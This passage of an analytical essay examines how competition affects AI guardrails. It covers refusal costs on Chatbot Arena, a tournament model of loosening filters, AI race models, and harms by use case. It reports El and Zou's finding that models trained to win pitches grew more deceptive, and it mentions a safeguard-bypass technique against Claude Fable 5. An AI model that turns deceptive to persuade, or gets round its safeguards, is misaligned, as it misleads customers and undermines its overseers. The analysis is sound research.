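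Suppose a proprietary model's answers are worth 10 to a user and an open model's are worth 7. Neither model refuses safe requests, so the user chooses the proprietary model for all of them. The proprietary model refuses 40% of risky requests, while the open model refuses 5%. For these requests, the expected value is 6 from the proprietary model and about 6.7 from the open one, so the user chooses the weaker model. If both had to refuse 40%, the values would be 6 and 4.2, and the user would choose the proprietary model for risky requests too.

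Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates follow this pattern. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they also refused more. Those refusals let lower-quality open models compete for risky requests. Requiring the same moderation of every model could therefore increase the proprietary models' market share. A less restricted model can be worth having for a downstream firm, even if it is worse at everything else, provided enough customers want what the better model refuses.

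However, the market shares in this analysis come from votes on a free website, and paying customers may not switch so easily. In a student thesis at New York University, Lisk (2026) used weekly data from OpenRouter, a service that offers many competing models through one interface. Between August 2025 and February 2026, customers switched among open models, or among proprietary ones, much more readily than between the two groups. Since switching on OpenRouter is technically easy, other differences between the groups must discourage customers from moving between them.

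*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, finds that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence. A firm may build on an open model just to save money, so a count of such firms wouldn't show how many had left closed models because of refusals.

### Training a model to win

The studies so far measure what a firm loses by using a guardrail. El and Zou instead trained models to win and then checked how this affected their honesty. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election and posting about the news.

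In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for the same real product. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personalities, who each chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that won the majority and discarded the loser. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. Each method used 1,024 products for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

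The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, and GPT-4o, acting as a checker, usually found more misconduct in their output. After Qwen was trained on customers' comments in the social media task, it won 57.5% of comparisons, and the share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the sales task, Llama won 55.9% after the same kind of training, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which was not in the product description.

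The published summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points increased deception by 5.7%, while the method that increased deception by 14.0% raised sales by 5.9 points. "Sales" here means wins in a direct comparison, not actual purchases.

The 14% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The rise in disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much less likely to be. But Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29% while its win rate improved. A second simulated audience was defined by age, income and similar facts instead of personality. With that audience, misrepresentation and populist language still rose on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement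 of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou also tested the Llama sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The gain in persuasiveness therefore seems real, but most of it must have come from better writing, or from exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag, such as a mention of "high-quality materials". Even if the customers had chosen every one of Llama's misleading pitches, replacing them all with average ones would have removed little more than 1 of the 5.9 points. A guardrail against plainly false claims would thus have reduced the gain only slightly in this experiment, though one that also forbade vague praise might have reduced it much more.

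The training rewarded rank in the strict sense, because a pitch that won narrowly counted as much as one that won easily. But El and Zou had no comparison group in which models learned only from their own results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of pressure to persuade in general. It does point to a way guardrails can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. An agency that kept retraining its chatbot on conversations that ended quickly might teach it to sound certain about refund law while still instructing it to be careful.

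### From votes to purchases

None of this research covers a firm's actual choice of supplier. A Chatbot Arena voter pays nothing, sees one answer from each model, and can leave without acting on either. A travel manager signing a contract has to consider price, reliability, data protection and what happens when something goes wrong. People who vote against a refusal may still want their bank's chatbot to be cautious.

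Votes probably overstate how much guardrails hurt a firm's sales when the buyer has to live with the consequences of an answer. A confident but wrong answer about refunds looks better than a refusal during voting, but much worse once the traveller misses the deadline. Votes are a better guide when the buyer also judges by immediate results, as the employer does in its one-month trial. In automated work, votes may understate the effect on sales, because a voter who gets a refusal loses one answer, while a firm may lose the whole job.

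The mix of requests also differs, since visitors to a public chat site ask for jokes and test the models' limits, and few travellers do either. Within a single field, Campbell and colleagues found rates ranging from zero for logs to 43.8% for securing systems, so an average is a poor guide to a particular product. A firm would have to run its own customers' requests through each model and count the mistakes in both directions.

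Guardrails can also protect a firm's access to its model. In 2026, a technique for getting round Claude Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned at the start of July with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. An interruption like that could harm a product built on one of these models more than many months of unnecessary refusals.

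### Better-aimed guardrails

How much a guardrail lowers a model's win rate depends heavily on how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Of the ethical refusals that Pasch found, 70% were responses to requests that the moderation tool had not flagged, such as those for light-hearted jokes or about cheating in video games. If the models had refused only flagged requests, the average loss in win rate would have fallen from about 1 point to at most 0.3. The tool misses some harmful requests, so part of that improvement would have come from answering them.

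Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model chooses what to refuse with Youden's J, the share of high-risk requests it refuses minus the share of harmless ones. A model that refuses 90% of high-risk requests and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.8, while a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, although it ranked only seventh for overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at picking out the high-risk requests. The measure isn't a perfect guide to good judgement, because even the high-risk requests in the main test had a legitimate research purpose. Still, it shows that a model that refuses more often isn't necessarily better at refusing the right requests.

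In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing broad bans on topics with an assessment of what answering each request would contribute. They would base the decision on how much the answer would help an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how technically complex the task is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. A request to read a blog post about a known flaw would presumably pass. Some technical answers help attackers and defenders equally, so the framework wouldn't settle every case, but it would remove many of the refusals that Palmiotti and Suiche complained about.

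More accurate guardrails also reduce the pressure to switch them off. Suppose the travel chatbot refuses 4% of enquiries, and three-quarters of those are simple questions about published terms while the rest call for legal judgement. With a crude filter, the agency must either give up all 4% or risk answering the legal questions badly. With an accurate one, the chatbot could answer the simple questions and pass only 1% of enquiries to staff. Loosening the filter further would then gain the agency at most 1 percentage point, all of it from legal questions the chatbot should not answer.

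## Choosing how far to loosen a model when rank pays

An agency that loosens its chatbot's guardrails gains some performance and risks more accidents. A small model can show how far the agency would loosen them if the account goes to whoever ranks first. The model is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. It keeps Lazear and Rosen's contest, but the agency chooses a guardrail setting instead of a level of effort.

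### Two firms choose a setting

Each of two firms chooses a looseness u, from 0 for the strictest setting to 1 for the loosest. Its performance is k × u plus luck, so k is the number of points it gains by moving from the strictest setting to the loosest. Loosening has a private cost of D × u²/2, the amount the firm itself expects to pay for complaints, refunds and repairs. This cost rises slowly at first and then faster, as it would if the firm removed needless refusals before those that prevent real harm. The firm that ranks first receives W and the other receives nothing.

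With G as the chance of winning for a given lead, firm i expects to end up with

W × G(k·u_i − k·u_j) − D·u_i²/2

As with effort in Lazear and Rosen's model, two identical firms make the same choice and stop where the marginal gain, here W × k × g(0), equals the marginal cost, D × u. The setting is therefore

u* = W × k × g(0) / D

If this comes to more than 1, both choose 1.

Suppose the account is worth $100 million in profit, which is enormous for a travel agency but keeps the arithmetic close to the earlier example. Let k be 5 points, D be $20 million and each firm's luck have a standard deviation of 10. Then g(0) is about 0.0282 and u* is about 0.71. Both firms perform 3.5 points better than they would at the strictest setting, so each still wins half the time. Each also pays about $5 million in private costs, so it expects to net $45 million, compared with $50 million if both had stayed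 at the strictest setting.

Neither firm would choose to stay there. A firm facing a fully restrained rival does best at a looseness of about 0.68. Its chance of winning rises to almost 60% and its expected payoff to about $54.9 million, while the rival's expected payoff falls to $40.4 million. The rival can get back to roughly $45 million by loosening too. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each firm gains by loosening, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had loosened.

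The online explainer *Safety and performance with competing managers* gives a simpler example. Two managers can each take a risk that triples their own payoff but has a 50% chance of leaving everyone with nothing. If both play safe, each gets 1. If only one takes the risk, that manager expects 1.5 and the other 0.5, and if both do, each expects 0.75. Each manager's risk endangers the other, whereas in the guardrail model each firm bears losses only from its own accidents, and the dilemma arises because the firms are competing for a fixed prize.

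The best setting in the guardrail model stays between about 0.68 and 0.71 whatever the rival chooses, so the model does not explain why players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment tended to copy their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han compare this behaviour to tit-for-tat, the strategy of repeating the other player's last move, which is common when people play a prisoner's dilemma many times. The guardrail model cannot represent that strategy because it has only one round.

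### Prizes, luck and private costs

Each row of the table changes one number in the example and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Looseness each firm chooses | Private cost to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.71 | $5.0 million |
| Prize of $50 million | 0.35 | $1.2 million |
| Prize of $200 million | 1 | $10.0 million |
| Luck with a standard deviation of 20 | 0.35 | $1.2 million |
| Luck with a standard deviation of 5 | 1 | $10.0 million |
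| D of $40 million | 0.35 | $2.5 million |
| D of $10 million | 1 | $5.0 million |
| Full loosening worth only 1 point | 0.14 | $0.2 million |

The last row may be the most realistic. In Pasch's data from Chatbot Arena, ethical refusals lowered the average model's win rate by only about 1 percentage point. If that is all a firm can gain, it would loosen its model only slightly from the strictest setting, even for a $100 million prize. A security or biotechnology firm, whose ordinary work triggers far more refusals, could have a much larger k.

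Both firms are better off when accidents cost them more. Doubling D halves the looseness they choose and cuts what each ends up paying from $5.0 million to $2.5 million. Each firm would like its rival to face higher costs, and would benefit even from a rule that raised costs for both.

As with effort, payment by output can have the same effect as a prize for rank. In the example, one more point of performance is worth W × g(0), or about $2.8 million, to each firm. A firm with no rival would also choose 0.71 if it earned that much per point, but would choose 0.25 if it earned only $1 million per point.

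### When an accident loses the contest

So far an accident costs money but does not affect who wins. Now suppose that a firm has an accident with probability q × u, and that the customer hears about it in time and gives the account to the rival.

If both firms start at the strictest setting, each wins half the time. A small amount of loosening adds k × g(0) per unit of u to a firm's chance of winning on performance, but takes away q/2, because half of the disqualifications would hit a firm that was going to win. The private cost of the first step is close to zero. Loosening therefore pays only if

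k × g(0) > q/2

In the example, the left side is about 0.14, so q must be below about 0.28. A risk well below that still has a strong effect. The two firms settle at a looseness of 0.39 instead of 0.71 if q is 0.1, and at 0.15 if q is 0.2.

This condition does not depend on the size of the prize, because a bigger account raises both the gain from winning and the loss from being disqualified. But a fixed dollar cost deters less as the prize grows.

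But q counts only the accidents that come to light before the customer decides. If the loosest setting is certain to cause an accident, but the employer hears of only one accident in four before the trial ends, q is 0.25 and a little loosening is still worthwhile. If the travellers who got wrong refund advice find out only after the trial, q is close to zero.

The closest published work to this condition is about cheating in sport. Kräkel (2005), in *Doping in Contest-Like Situations*, adds two things to Lazear and Rosen's contest: a forbidden boost to performance and a chance of disqualification for using it. Players decide whether to dope and then how hard to train. Doping improves a player's chance of winning, which Kräkel calls the likelihood effect. It also changes how hard both players train, and therefore their training costs (the cost effect). A doped player is also less likely to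 benefit from a rival's disqualification, because both of them may be disqualified (the windfall-profit effect).

The guardrail model also has a windfall effect. When the rival uses the loosest setting, a strict firm has a fair chance of getting the account by default, so it starts to loosen only if q is below about 0.21, compared with 0.28 against a strict rival. The effect occurs only if the customer gives the account to the remaining firm instead of cancelling the contest.

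Two of Kräkel's other results apply less well to firms. One is that a generous prize for the loser discourages doping, because a disqualified player forfeits that prize too. But an agency that loses the account usually gets nothing anyway. The other is that, under assumptions Kräkel considers reasonable, the favourite is more likely to dope than the underdog. Doping puts the favourite so far ahead that both players train less, which saves the favourite money. Changing a filter could have this effect only if it put one agency so far ahead that both gave up on improving their chatbots in other ways.

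### When customers gain from loosening

Loosening that gains the firms nothing can still benefit the customer, as effort can in Lazear and Rosen's contest. In the example, the customer gets a chatbot that performs 3.5 points better.

Suppose the customer uses only the winner's product and values each point of performance at V. The two firms together pay about $10 million for those 3.5 points, so the customer and firms gain as a group if V is more than about $2.8 million. The best setting for the group is V × k/(2D). If V is $2 million, that setting is 0.25, and the firms loosen far too much. If V is about $5.6 million, they happen to choose the best setting. If V is $8 million, the best setting is 1, and the firms are too strict.

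Kräkel reaches a similar conclusion about doping. If the organiser chooses the prizes that maximise welfare, doping by both players raises welfare, because it adds to their output without changing how hard they train. Kräkel calls this result curious and notes that it leaves out the athletes' health and the spectators' disgust. The result is less curious for chatbots, because customers can use the extra answers, whereas nobody needs a cyclist to climb a mountain faster. But the calculation for chatbots also leaves out the damage to travellers and hotels.

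### Models of races between AI developers

Researchers have built several theoretical models in which companies compete to develop AI and can get ahead by neglecting safety. These mostly concern developers and very large disasters, so only some of their assumptions apply to a firm that adjusts someone else's AI model.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s. If X_p and X_s are the amounts spent on each,

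p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the spending is, while α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with it. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. Each developer avoids a disaster with probability s/(1 + s). In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, in which case nobody collects the prize and everyone suffers a further loss. In another version, only the winner can cause one.

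Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values, so their claims are patterns that held in every case they tried, not theorems. Among identical developers, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that performance grows faster than safety. A very large subsidy to a single developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. A small subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely.

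Unlike a tournament, their rule makes a developer's chance of winning equal to its share of total performance, so a developer with 55 points wins 52.4% of the time against one with 50. In the guardrail example, the same 5-point lead wins about 64% of the time. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a 52.4% chance of the whole prize is worth the same as a 52.4% share of it, so this contest creates the same incentives as competition for market share. If the two firms in the guardrail example each started with 50 points and competed under this rule, they would choose a looseness of about 0.12 instead of 0.71.

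Jensen and colleagues also distinguish performance that comes from investment, which they model, from performance that comes from how a company uses its product. For example, a carmaker could allow a self-driving mode only on highways or also on city streets. They expect extra performance of the second kind to make the same level of safety more expensive. A downstream firm that loosens a filter is also choosing how to use its product, so the tradeoff between safety and performance applies. The results about the price of computing power do not, because changing a filter requires hardly any computing power.

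*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a rule much closer to a tournament. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

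Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is x × s × e/µ. The extra risk of disaster matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is x/n. The two are equal when

s = µ/(e × n)

or when s reaches its maximum of 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

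Enmity has the same role here as the prize gap in the guardrail model, and the spread of capabilities has the same role as luck. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies what happens if the winner has to give away part of its profits. Effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, for example, if the winner gives away half and the teams consider a donation 40% as bad as a disaster. A smaller prize gap would likewise make firms loosen their models less.

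More information can make a disaster more likely. With two teams and µ and e still at 1, the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know their own capabilities, and stays at 67% if they also know each other's. When everything is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 therefore chooses 0.3, and one that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Two agencies with close scores on a public leaderboard could face similar pressure to take fewer precautions.

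The effect of extra rivals depends on who pays for accidents. In the guardrail model, ten firms competing for the same $100 million would each choose a looseness of about 0.38, because one more point rarely decides a contest among ten. Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams increases the danger when capabilities are unknown or public, partly because a team's own recklessness harms it only if it wins. Downstream firms are somewhere in between, because both agencies handle complaints during the trial but only the winner pays for accidents during the contract. If the private cost in the two-firm example fell only on the winner, both firms would choose the loosest setting.

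### Shared disasters and repeated contests

These race models assume that a disaster takes the prize away from every competitor. That assumption does not fit a travel agency, which may even win an account because a rival's chatbot is faulty. The difference matters because developers in the models neglect safety for two reasons: they want to win, and they ignore part of the danger they create for one another.

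Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of the contest from the effect of developers not taking full account of the danger they create. In an illustrative scenario with three developers, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 12% if a lottery decides who gets the prize, so that speed no longer helps to win it, and to 6% under a common rule that maximises the developers' joint payoff. Removing the contest first therefore accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points, or about 91% of the difference. That share drops to about 39% if each developer already has to take full account of the danger it creates. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the developers would devote half their computing power to the race, which largely builds in a strong effect. Comparing the race with a lottery is still a good way to isolate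 the effect of rank, and an experiment on guardrails could use the same method.

The risk of a shared disaster can also keep companies in a race they expect to lose money on. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that this happens once the market is large enough. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. By contrast, an agency that expects to lose money on a trial can decline to take part.

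The guardrail model has its own questionable assumption, that safety always reduces performance. In Tsoy's supply-chain model it doesn't, and competition generally leads downstream firms to invest more in safety.

Most of these models also allow each company only one decision, although an agency can change a filter at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two developers adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Getting ahead of that research exposes both to a disaster. Both race when the danger is low. When it is high, the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At levels in between, either pattern can last. Restraint is harder to sustain if developers can hide new capabilities for a while.

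Repeated contests could help downstream firms too, even without a shared disaster. In the guardrail example, a firm that breaks a mutual restraint gains $4.9 million once. If its rival then loosens for good, the firm that broke the restraint loses about $5 million in every later contest. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if each contest has at least about a 50% chance of being followed by another like it. But this works only if each firm can tell what the other has done. An agency can't see its rival's filter settings, though it could pose as a customer and ask the rival's chatbot about refunds.

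## Who bears the harm

In the guardrail model, D covers only the damage that the firm itself pays for. If H is the full damage and s is the share the firm pays, then D = s × H, and the rest of H is external harm.

Suppose H is $40 million, so the $20 million in the earlier example is half of the total. Each firm then chooses a looseness of 0.71 and causes about $10 million of damage, half of which falls on other people. A firm that had to pay for all the damage it caused would choose 0.35 and cause about $2.5 million. A firm that paid for only a quarter would choose the loosest setting and cause $20 million, leaving others to bear $15 million.

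Nobody seems to have measured s for AI products. Evidence from the car industry and a model of an AI supply chain suggest that s can determine whether competition makes firms more or less careful.

### Tests that customers want to pass

New York State requires emissions tests for cars but leaves the testing to licensed private businesses, most of which also repair cars. Drivers want their cars to pass, and if a dirty car does, its fumes spread among so many people that its driver suffers very little of the harm. Because the state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, a garage can win customers by being lenient but not by offering a discount.

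Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests carried out by 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year. A garage that lost a driver also lost servicing and repair work worth far more than the test fee. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost more than $2,200 a year to service and repair, and about half of such revenue is gross profit.

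The researchers could not observe fraud directly, so they looked for pass rates that were higher than the cars' characteristics could explain. For each facility, they counted the other facilities within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. They then compared cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage, year and neighbourhood.

Each additional rival raised the pass rate, which averaged 93%, by 0.089 percentage points. At that rate, about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise fail passes instead. The first rival seems to have the largest effect, about three times the average, and pass rates kept rising up to the fifth or sixth rival.

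Neighbourhoods with many garages differ from those with few in many ways, so the best evidence that competition raised pass rates comes from comparing older and newer cars. The rules made the test easier to manipulate for cars from before the 2001 model year. For those cars, each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points, while for newer ones it made almost no difference. Better maintenance in crowded areas would probably have raised pass rates for both groups. Rivals also made no significant difference to the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

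The comparison with fleet facilities is less clear. Fleet facilities test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or utility vans, so they have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues expected nearby facilities to have no effect on them, but the estimates imply that a fleet facility's pass rate fell by about 0.8 points for each nearby facility. Having other facilities nearby evidently doesn't raise pass rates by itself, but competition can't explain why the fleet facilities' rates fell.

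New facilities reacted about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did, and the researchers conclude that newcomers lead a race to the bottom. But with no rivals nearby, newcomers had a pass rate about 1 percentage point lower than established facilities. By these estimates, newcomers were more lenient only when they had at least five rivals nearby, and only about 6% of facilities had that many.

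Competition seems to have reduced the share of strict facilities more than it increased the share of very lenient ones. Of the facilities with no rival nearby, 10.9% were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of those with at least one. The difference at the lenient end was not statistically significant.

The researchers estimate that nearby rivals led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. They estimate that the added pollution equaled that of about a million average cars, but this assumes that the extra cars that passed were among the dirtiest 1% on the road. They acknowledge that their results can't prove causation, partly because the number of rivals in an area is not random.

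A garage gained a little business from each driver it pleased, whatever its rank, so the garages were not competing in a tournament. Penalties were rare. In 2010 the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, together fewer than one facility in 50. If AI firms loosened their guardrails as their markets became more crowded, that alone would not show that competition by rank was the reason.

### Harm that buyers can't see

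Unlike drivers who look for a lenient garage, a car buyer may benefit from a manufacturer's laxity without knowing about it. In *The Effect of Tightening Standards on Automakers’ Non‐compliance*, Hu, Chopra and Chen (2021) used roadside measurements of nitrogen oxides from 148,837 vehicles in the European Union, made by 42 carmakers, and found that carmakers whose customers had more substitutes broke the emissions limits more often.

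Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen’s Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017), which describes an earlier version of the research, gives a likely reason. Cutting these emissions is expensive and tends to make engines less efficient, and buyers have almost no way to check them. A carmaker that neglects emissions can therefore offer a lower price or a better engine. According to Luce's *Tightening Vehicle Emissions Standards Resulted in Higher Rates of Automaker Non-Compliance* (2021), buyers care most about price and safety.

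Carmakers did meet the limits where doing so cost them little. In the earlier version of the research, they complied more on expensive cars, whose profit margins could absorb the cost, and on low-powered cars, whose buyers cared less about acceleration. A firm that builds on an AI model might likewise keep the guardrails its customers never notice and loosen the ones customers complain about, regardless of how dangerous each change is.

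The evidence on competition is weaker than the evidence on standards. Hu and colleagues used sudden changes in the limits to show that tighter standards caused more violations when monitoring was poor. They had no similar change in competition, so they could show only that it was associated with violations. In the earlier version, tighter standards had almost twice the effect of both measures of competition combined. Roadside readings also don't show whether a carmaker set out to deceive regulators, as Volkswagen did, or tried to comply and failed.

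Less rivalry would not necessarily protect outsiders, because competitors can all save money by agreeing to neglect harm to them. In July 2021, for example, the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had colluded to restrict the effectiveness of diesel emission controls.

### Accidents that the firm pays for

Tsoy's supply-chain model, in which accidents cost the competing agencies money, has four stages. The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, and the agencies then choose how much to sell. Tsoy works backwards from the last stage because the provider and the agencies anticipate what will happen later.

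An agency's cost per sale, before the model fee, is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the number of safety examples that the provider uses in training, and k is the number that the agency adds. The provider's examples are less relevant to travel, so they count for less. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of them count as much as 100 of the agency's. The second term is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and β determines how quickly it falls. Everything else is included in a.

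Each agency has a target level of safety and tops up whatever the provider supplies. If the target is 400 and the provider's training is worth 100, the agency adds 300. If the provider's training is worth 200, the agency adds only 200, and its customers are no safer. The provider raises overall safety only if its training exceeds the agency's target.

Competition makes agencies spend more on safety because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take sales from its rivals. In Tsoy's equations, if two agencies offer services that are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), a safety improvement that raises one agency's profit by $100,000 lowers the other's by $40,000. The agency would pay up to $100,000 for the improvement, but an owner of both agencies would pay only up to $60,000. With five agencies, the four rivals lose a total of about $73,000, so the joint gain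 is only about $27,000.

Tsoy compares competing agencies with the same number of agencies acting together, so the result does not show that more rivals make a market safer. When more agencies share a market, each sells less and has fewer accidents to prevent. With substitutability at 0.8 and β at 1, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's safety target by about 20%. Making two agencies' services more alike also lowers the target until substitutability reaches two-thirds, then raises it.

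Having more agencies as customers gives the provider more reason to invest in safety, because its work benefits all of them at once. With enough customers, it may do so much that the agencies add nothing of their own. But it may still invest less than would be best for the industry. Suppose more safety training by the provider would save each of ten agencies $10,000 of its own safety spending, and the provider can capture half of that through higher fees. The provider would earn $50,000, so it wouldn't do the training if it cost $80,000, even though the agencies would save $100,000 in total. The agencies would gain by paying the provider more as a group, but each bargains alone.

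Agencies that use an open-weight model don't benefit from a provider's continuing investment, and Tsoy finds that their overall safety is generally lower. Shifting existing liability between the provider and the agencies doesn't change safety in Tsoy's model, because the provider passes on its share through higher fees.

The model covers ordinary errors, such as bad advice, but not catastrophes. It also assumes that safety training never makes a chatbot less useful. In Tsoy's account, firms already aim for the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness, and more data only helps them reach it. The model therefore can't show what a firm does when it could win customers by loosening safety restrictions.

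In an extension, Tsoy counts customers' uncompensated losses, which the firms ignore, as part of social welfare. Counting them can raise or lower the best level of safety spending. The best level can fall because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, so the agency sells more, and more sales bring more of the accidents that training can't prevent. The extension counts harm only to customers, so it still leaves out others who lose, such as the hotel with an empty room.

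### What turns the pressure around

Being lax brings a testing garage more business, but in Tsoy's model it only adds to costs. In both cases, competition strengthens an incentive firms already have. The table compares these cases with the contest over guardrails from the previous section.

| | Vehicle testing | Tsoy's model | Contest over guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a firm earns | Some profit from each customer it keeps | Some profit from each sale | A prize for finishing first |
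| Who pays for the harm | Mostly strangers | The firm | The firm pays a share |
| What more safety does | Drives customers away | Lowers the firm's costs | Lowers the firm's score |
| Effect of rivalry | More leniency | More safety than maximises joint profit | Looser guardrails |

Most chatbots probably fall between the first two columns, because a looser setting saves the firm some money but exposes it to some claims. Suppose a travel agency saves $6 whenever its chatbot answers a legal question instead of passing it to staff. One answer in 20 is wrong and costs a traveller $200, so the expected harm is $10 per question. If the agency compensates every misinformed traveller, it loses $4 per question by letting the chatbot answer. If only a quarter of them complain and are compensated, it pays an average of $2.50 per question and gains $3.50. The agency loses money only if more than 60%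 of them complain.

Even when a company must fully compensate the people it harms, a tournament can make it profitable to risk the harm. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 enquiries in the trial are legal questions. If the chatbot answers them all, five travellers get wrong answers and the agency loses $400 after its savings. But it also settles 1% more enquiries, which adds a point to its score. If luck plays the same role as in the first worked example, this raises its chance of winning by nearly 3 percentage points. The agency therefore gains from answering if winning the account would bring more than about $14,000 in profit, unless the employer hears about the mistakes in time to disqualify it.

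The two cases differ because Tsoy assumes that no firm can use AI to drive its rivals out of the market. In a tournament, a small advantage can win everything, so an agency will accept losses on individual customers to gain that advantage. Making firms pay for the harm they cause therefore works less well when the prize is large and the contest is close.

### Five uses

Who is harmed when a model misbehaves depends largely on what the firm uses it for. The last column of this table is a judgement based on who would notice the harm and could make the firm pay for it.

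| Use | Who suffers most directly | How likely the firm is to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | The customer | Likely only if the customer notices |
| Medical advice | The patient | More likely for a clinic than a general health app |
| Marketing | Consumers and rival companies | Unlikely for consumers, more likely for rivals |
| Security testing | The client, or a stranger whose systems someone attacks | Likely for the client, unlikely for the stranger |
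| Companion apps | The user and the user's family | Unlikely unless the harm is severe |

A case much like the travel example has already occurred in customer service. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after the trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline denied liability for the chatbot's answer, but in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal disagreed and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The ruling establishes that a firm can't simply blame its chatbot, but the sum is small for an airline. If one misinformed passenger in 50 won that amount, the expected cost would be about C$13 per misinformed passenger.

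That passenger noticed the mistake because the airline refused to pay the discount. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that no refund is available, the customer may never find out, and the firm keeps the money. A company therefore has more reason to prevent errors that favour its customers than errors that favour itself. Loosening a guardrail on legal questions could produce both kinds of error, but complaints would mainly reveal those that favour customers.

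Medical errors can be far more serious, but it is often hard to prove what caused the harm, because a patient who was already ill may recover slowly for many reasons besides a chatbot's advice. A hospital that gives its doctors an AI tool is closer to Tsoy's firms than a general health app is, because it has professional staff who can test the tool and it already answers for their mistakes. People who use a health app can judge an answer's tone more easily than its accuracy. Excessive caution also harms patients if it stops them getting useful information, so the strictest model isn't necessarily the safest.

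Marketing is the closest of the five to vehicle testing. The client gains if an advertisement exaggerates, while consumers pay for a product that disappoints them. Each consumer's loss may be too small to pursue. A rival that loses sales has more money at stake and probably has lawyers, so it may challenge some of these advertisements. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* describes a hypothetical case in which a competitor sues a five-person marketing shop because its AI-written copy used the competitor's trademarked slogan. Advertising agencies also often compete for a single account, so marketing combines pressure to outrank rivals with harm to outsiders.

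A security company has a strong commercial reason to prevent the model in its testing tool from damaging clients' systems, but a weaker one to prevent damage to strangers' systems. If the model crashes a client's payment system, the client will know whom to blame and probably has a contract to rely on. If someone falsely claims permission and uses the same tool on a stranger's network, the victim may never learn which product was involved.

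Companion apps, which offer conversation and emotional support, are harder to classify because the user may want the looser behaviour that causes the harm. A user who grows dependent on a chatbot may also be one of the company's best customers. The company then gets little warning from complaints, and a more permissive chatbot may draw users away from a careful one. Severe harm can still lead to a lawsuit. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's claims against the company behind Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son to proceed. The judge did not find the company liable, but a company facing such a claim has to take the possible cost seriously.

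### Insurance and business buyers

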